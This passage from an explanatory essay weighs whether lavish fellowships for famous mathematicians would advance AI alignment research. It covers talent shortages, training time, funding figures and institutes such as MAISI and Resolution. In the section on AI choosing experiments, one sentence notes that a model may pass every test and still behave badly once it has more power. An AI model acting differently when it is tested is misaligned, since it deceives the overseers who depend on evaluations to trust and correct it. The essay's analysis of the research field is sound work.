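Interest may be easier to find now than in 2022, because AI has become harder for mathematicians to ignore. Tao belongs to a UCLA team that won a grant to build an AI research partner, according to UCLA Samueli's *UCLA Computer Scientists, Mathematician Terence Tao Awarded Laude Moonshots Grant*. Other mathematicians are hostile to the AI industry. Howlett (2026), in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion of their discipline*, reports that 25 Fields medallists signed a declaration about a "severe misalignment" between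 the technology industry and mathematics. Some of them might welcome a way to make AI safer, but others might distrust any offer from people who made their money in AI.

### Whether brilliance transfers

Yudkowsky thinks the plan would fail even if the geniuses accepted. Most of them became famous in fields where people can quickly tell whether a result is right, and they may do much worse without that feedback. They probably would not know what the real difficulties in alignment are. The funders would not know either, so they could not tell good work from bad unless Yudkowsky evaluated all of it, and he said he did not have the stamina.

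Colbourn replies that this may be true but somebody should test it, and has offered to contribute a significant fraction of their own net worth. The panel is meant to solve part of the problem by letting experienced researchers choose the fellows for donors who cannot judge alignment research. Colbourn also accepts that success in one field is an imperfect guide to success in another. Michael Jordan, for instance, was the best basketball player of his time but never became a top baseball player. A funder who has to bet on someone should still bet on the person with the best record.

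The panel helps choose people, but someone also has to judge their work. If Yudkowsky is right that hardly anyone can recognise good alignment work, a trial of the fellowship would not settle the argument, because the funders could not tell whether the papers it produced, however clever, made AI less dangerous. A trial is informative only where other people can check the results.

Mathematics has an advantage here because software can now check long proofs line by line. But a correct proof may concern the wrong property. Someone could prove that an AI will never disobey an instruction, for example, without showing that it will interpret instructions as people intend. The hard part is turning a vague idea such as "safe" into a definition worth proving things about.

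Some researchers think this skill does transfer. The founders of the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI) come from cryptography and other fields where people turned vague concepts into precise definitions, then built mechanisms that satisfy them. They hope to do the same for AI safety and to find out which guarantees are impossible. Tsimerman makes a similar case for mathematicians in Be Giant's *Canada's star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence*. He says that nobody yet has the right ideas for building a safe superintelligence, and that mathematicians are used to working on problems whose answers they don't know.

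Others think OpenAI's recruitment of Tsimerman is a waste of his talent. Luca Ambrogioni, a professor of machine learning, compared it to hiring the footballer Lionel Messi as a project manager. The comparison is fair if safety work is mainly running experiments and co-ordinating teams, but much less fair if the field is short of ideas.

### The closest attempt so far

In September 2026 Tsimerman announced the Mathematical AI Safety Institute (MAISI), which he co-founded and serves as scientific director. It will bring up to 30 mathematics professors to the San Francisco Bay Area for a semester to work with AI researchers, according to *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute* (Hemmadi, 2026). Coefficient Giving supplied an initial $10 million.

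MAISI resembles Colbourn's plan in that a Fields medallist leads it and its visitors come from outside the field and learn about alignment before trying to contribute. But it costs far less. The initial grant comes to about $333,000 for each of 30 professors, and it has to cover the institute's other costs as well as their pay. At Colbourn's rate of $5 million a year per person, half a year would cost $2.5 million each, or $75 million for all 30.

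MAISI's first full research semester begins in January 2027, so it has no results yet. Good results would show that mathematicians can contribute, and perhaps that a respected colleague can recruit them without salaries like Colbourn's, but they would not show that his salaries were worth paying.

The institute also avoids a problem raised by one of Colbourn's readers, who described AI safety as a social scene centred on the Bay Area and thought many good scientists would not fit in. Making the field more like an ordinary academic discipline, with results written to academic standards, might attract more of them than high pay. MAISI will be in the Bay Area, but it will run seminars, working groups and guest lectures much like a university mathematics department.

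Cheaper programmes already offer something similar. PIBBSS's *Research Residency 2026* paid between $6,000 and $15,000 for six weeks on mathematical approaches to alignment. Britain's AI Security Institute runs a research fund, the Alignment Project, with total funding of £27 million, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. If the fund's first 60 projects used all of that, they would get an average of £450,000 each, so one of Colbourn's $5 million fellowships would pay for about eight such grants. Colbourn concedes that promising students might be better value than famous professors, but notes that many organisations already recruit students and nobody was recruiting at the very top.

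### Why people take longer than money

Funders can now move quickly. Coefficient Giving approved the grant for Tsimerman's institute 12 days after the first conversation. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* reports that the grant took six weeks from first conversation to confirmation.

Training researchers takes much longer. MATS, one of the main training programmes for new safety researchers, set a deadline of 18 January 2026 for applications to a 12-week programme that began in June. About three-quarters of its fellows continue for another six to twelve months, and someone who did so would finish 13 to 19 months after the application deadline. The winter programme ends in April 2027, seven months after its September 2026 deadline, without any extension.

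Suppose a new hire costs $400,000 a year, including overheads, and needs nine months to become productive. During those nine months, an experienced researcher spends a fifth of their time on supervision and so loses 0.15 years of research. If the threat is two years away, the new hire does 1.25 years of useful work. Subtracting the supervisor's lost time leaves the field with a gain of 1.1 research-years for $800,000. If the threat is ten years away, the field gains 9.1 research-years for $4 million.

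| Time until the threat | Research-years gained per hire | Total cost | Cost per research-year | Research-years per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.10 | $400,000 | $4,000,000 | 0.25 |
| 2 years | 1.10 | $800,000 | $727,000 | 1.4 |
| 5 years | 4.10 | $2,000,000 | $488,000 | 2.1 |
| 10 years | 9.10 | $4,000,000 | $440,000 | 2.3 |

A dollar buys about 40% less research if the threat is two years away than if it is ten years away. Hiring for a near threat may still be worthwhile, since each research-year may matter more when fewer people have time to contribute. With one year left, though, a dollar buys about a ninth as much research as with ten. If supervision took a third of the experienced researcher's time instead of a fifth, a new hire would add nothing with one year left.

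Spending faster also requires more hires. An organisation needs 10 hires to spend $40 million on salaries over ten years, but 50 at once to spend it over two. Supervising those 50 would occupy ten experienced researchers full-time for nine months, and few organisations can spare that many.

The cost of a research-year from Colbourn's fellows depends mainly on how quickly they learn. Colbourn thinks a week of reading might be enough, because the field is young and has no settled methods to master. A fellow who is productive after a week costs about $5.1 million per research-year. One who needs nine months has only three months left in the year and costs $20 million per research-year, not counting supervision. To be worth the money, the quick learner would have to be 7 times as productive as an ordinary hire who has two years, and the slow learner 27 times. Someone who finds an idea that everybody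 else has missed could plausibly be that productive, but someone who runs experiments is unlikely to be.

This arithmetic is a reason to spend on people who already know the field. Without waiting nine months for anyone to train, a donor with a short horizon could pay an experienced safety researcher to leave a less useful job, give a good team more computing power, or hire an administrator so that researchers have more time for research.

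### Research that cannot be split up

Adding people also does less to speed up research when some steps have to wait for others. Suppose a project needs ten years of work by one researcher. Eight of those years consist of separate tasks that several people could do at once. The other two are a chain of steps in which each depends on the result before. With *n* researchers, the project takes

2 + 8/n years

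Four researchers would finish the project in four years, eight would finish it in three, and even a thousand would need slightly more than two. A single researcher is therefore enough if the threat is ten years away, but no amount of hiring would get the project done in time if the threat is two years away.

Training makes the shortage of time worse. If the threat is three years away, eight experienced researchers can just finish the project in time. Newcomers who need nine months of training have two and a quarter years left, and the chain of steps takes two years. That leaves three months for the eight person-years of separate tasks, so the project would need 32 people, four times as many.

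Some problems, however, need one good idea that a small team could find alone. If each team has an independent 5% chance of finding it, ten teams have a 40% chance that at least one will, and twenty have a 64% chance. More people then help even when time is short. Colbourn has this kind of problem in mind. It favours recruiting from other fields, because teams with the same training are likely to miss the same things. But many of the teams would find nothing, and if the successful team needs a year to develop its idea, it has to start well before the threat arrives.

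### Whether the field lacks people or money

The most recent detailed count, *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025), found the equivalent of about 1,100 people working full-time on AI safety. About 600 did technical research and 500 did other work, such as policy. The total was about 400 in 2022, so the field grew by around 40% a year. One reader thought the count was probably well below the true figure because it left out dozens of organisations that do at least some safety work. The reply was that it covered organisations that focus on safety or contribute significantly to it, and that some of the missing ones had not come up in the search.

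At the same growth rate, the field would have had about 1,500 people in 2026. Coefficient Giving alone expected to commit more than $1 billion that year, or about $650,000 per person. Some of this money will last for several years, and much of it pays for computing power. Even so, funding has grown faster than the number of people. Coefficient Giving's funding grew sixfold in two years, while a field growing by 40% a year would not quite have doubled.

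Many people want to work on AI safety. Anthropic has taken more than 200 people into its safety fellowship since early 2025, and over 65% of them have published work from it. The main shortage is of people who can lead projects and supervise newcomers. Supervisors have so little time that organisations tend to hire only people who already need little help, so fewer newcomers get the experience they need to become supervisors. More money for junior salaries does not solve this problem, though money for training might, but only after some years.

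Coefficient Giving's $160 million grant to Resolution shows how a large funder deals with uncertainty about hiring. Resolution began as Sequent in June 2026, and Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026) dates the grant announcement to July. Only $108 million is certain. The other $52 million depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing power it needs. So Coefficient Giving was willing to commit the money within six weeks but did not assume that Resolution could find enough people to use all of it.

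Resolution wants to bring together theorists and experimental researchers and give them enough computing power to automate part of the work. It hopes either to find methods that give more confidence in alignment or to discover why alignment is so hard. It pays well above what nonprofits and universities normally offer, but it will not match the equity leading AI companies give their staff. It could hardly do so, since Meta's reported offer to Deitke was larger than Resolution's entire grant.

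Hiring success is also an imperfect measure of what a grant achieves. If Resolution hires a researcher who would otherwise have done equally good safety work at OpenAI, its staff grows without adding anyone to the field. The move helps only if the researcher can do better work at Resolution, or if OpenAI fills the vacancy with someone new to the field. Coefficient Giving thinks many people, especially employees of leading AI companies, could achieve more by starting their own projects.

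A lack of money can still hold back a particular project. Resolution says that nonprofits have long suffered from having far less capital than AI companies, and Coefficient Giving is encouraging its grantees to ask for more computing power and higher salaries. A large grant can immediately help a group that has good researchers but too few chips, though one with nobody to direct the work has to find people first, even if it has chips.

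### What a researcher adds when AI can choose the experiments

AI may also change which people are worth hiring. Much of a researcher's skill lies in choosing which experiment to run next. Suppose an AI system could choose experiments so well that it needed half as much computing power as the best human experts to reach the same result, and that its efficiency doubled every three months.

While a new researcher trained for nine months, the AI's efficiency would double three more times, reaching 16 times that of the best experts. An organisation that spent that time teaching someone to choose experiments would be teaching a skill it could soon buy more cheaply.

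Even then, researchers would have to decide what to measure and whether a good score would be reassuring. This is especially hard in alignment because a model may behave well in every test and still behave badly when it has more power.

If AI takes over the choice of experiments first, the most useful recruits are those who can set the questions and notice misleading answers. This favours senior researchers and changes the case for Colbourn's fellowship. In 2021 a Fields medallist might have been worth hiring for the ability to prove very hard theorems. AI can now prove many of them, so the medallist's main contribution would be to find the right definitions, as RESI and Tsimerman hope to do. Yudkowsky thinks funders cannot judge this contribution.

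Resolution plans for researchers and AI to work together. It argues that the best AI systems can now make real progress on theory, and that theorists have more ways to check an answer than people trying to raise a test score. If this works, each researcher could direct far more research, and a small number of very good people would matter more. But an experienced person can read only so many results a week. Once AI produces more than the staff can check, hiring someone who can check it is worth more than paying for more output.

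### How talent spending can do harm

Colbourn worries most that the fellowship could speed up AI. Some people might accept for the money alone. Others might join with good intentions, get used to being rich, and move to a company that pays them to build more capable systems. They might also come to believe that AI is less dangerous than they had thought. Colbourn suggests asking candidates for a rough research plan and continuing only with those who are clearly working on the central problem.

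How much this matters depends on how much harm each person who leaves to build more capable AI does. If that harm equals the good a safety researcher does, the fellowship helps as long as fewer than half leave. If the harm is four times as large, fewer than one in five can leave. AI companies already employ many talented people, so one more may make little difference to their progress. But the fellowship would deliberately choose people unlike their current employees, and some of them would never have thought about AI without it.

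The Meta offers weaken this objection, because AI companies can already find such people and pay them far more than a charity can. A fellow who would have joined Meta anyway does no extra harm by going there after a year of safety research. Colbourn also thought the publicity would attract little extra investment in AI, because investors were already putting in so much.

A subtler danger is irrelevant research that takes up other researchers' time. A famous mathematician might write a brilliant paper that has little to do with keeping AI under control, and others would feel obliged to study it. Suppose 30 fellows write two papers a year each, and 20 senior researchers each spend a day on every paper. Each year's papers would take 1,200 working days to read, or more than five years of one person's time, and senior researchers are the people the field can least spare. MAISI may add to this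 burden, since Tsimerman plans to bypass peer review when necessary and publish ideas quickly as blog posts or lecture notes. Useful ideas would reach other researchers sooner, but those researchers would have to work out for themselves which ideas are useful.

Colbourn thinks the field should accept a lot of irrelevant work to get more of the very best, and would ask fellows to take account of Yudkowsky's published list of reasons why alignment is so hard. Accepting the irrelevant work is reasonable if one great result is worth hundreds of poor papers, but somebody has to recognise that result for the field to gain anything from it.

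Very high pay can also cause resentment and push up other people's salaries. A fellow on $5 million a year would earn about 65 times as much as a MATS fellow, who receives a stipend of $6,400 a month. Colbourn would keep the fellowship separate from existing organisations to avoid such pay gaps between colleagues in the same office, but other employers would still have to compete. If competition raised the pay of 1,100 people by $100,000 each, it would cost $110 million a year and add no researchers. The same money would pay for 275 more researchers at $400,000 each, if enough qualified people existed. Higher pay is easier to defend when it keeps people who would otherwise leave for AI companies.

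A clumsy approach could also put off the people it is meant to recruit. P.'s readers criticised the draft email to Tao as pushy, and one warned that Tao gets so many messages from cranks that he would probably ignore it. Another pointed out that each bad attempt makes the next one less likely to succeed. Colbourn had kept the proposal fairly private for a similar reason, fearing that an offer from a lone cryptocurrency millionaire would make the whole field look foolish. P. set the email aside after hearing that someone with a much better chance of persuading Tao would soon contact him.
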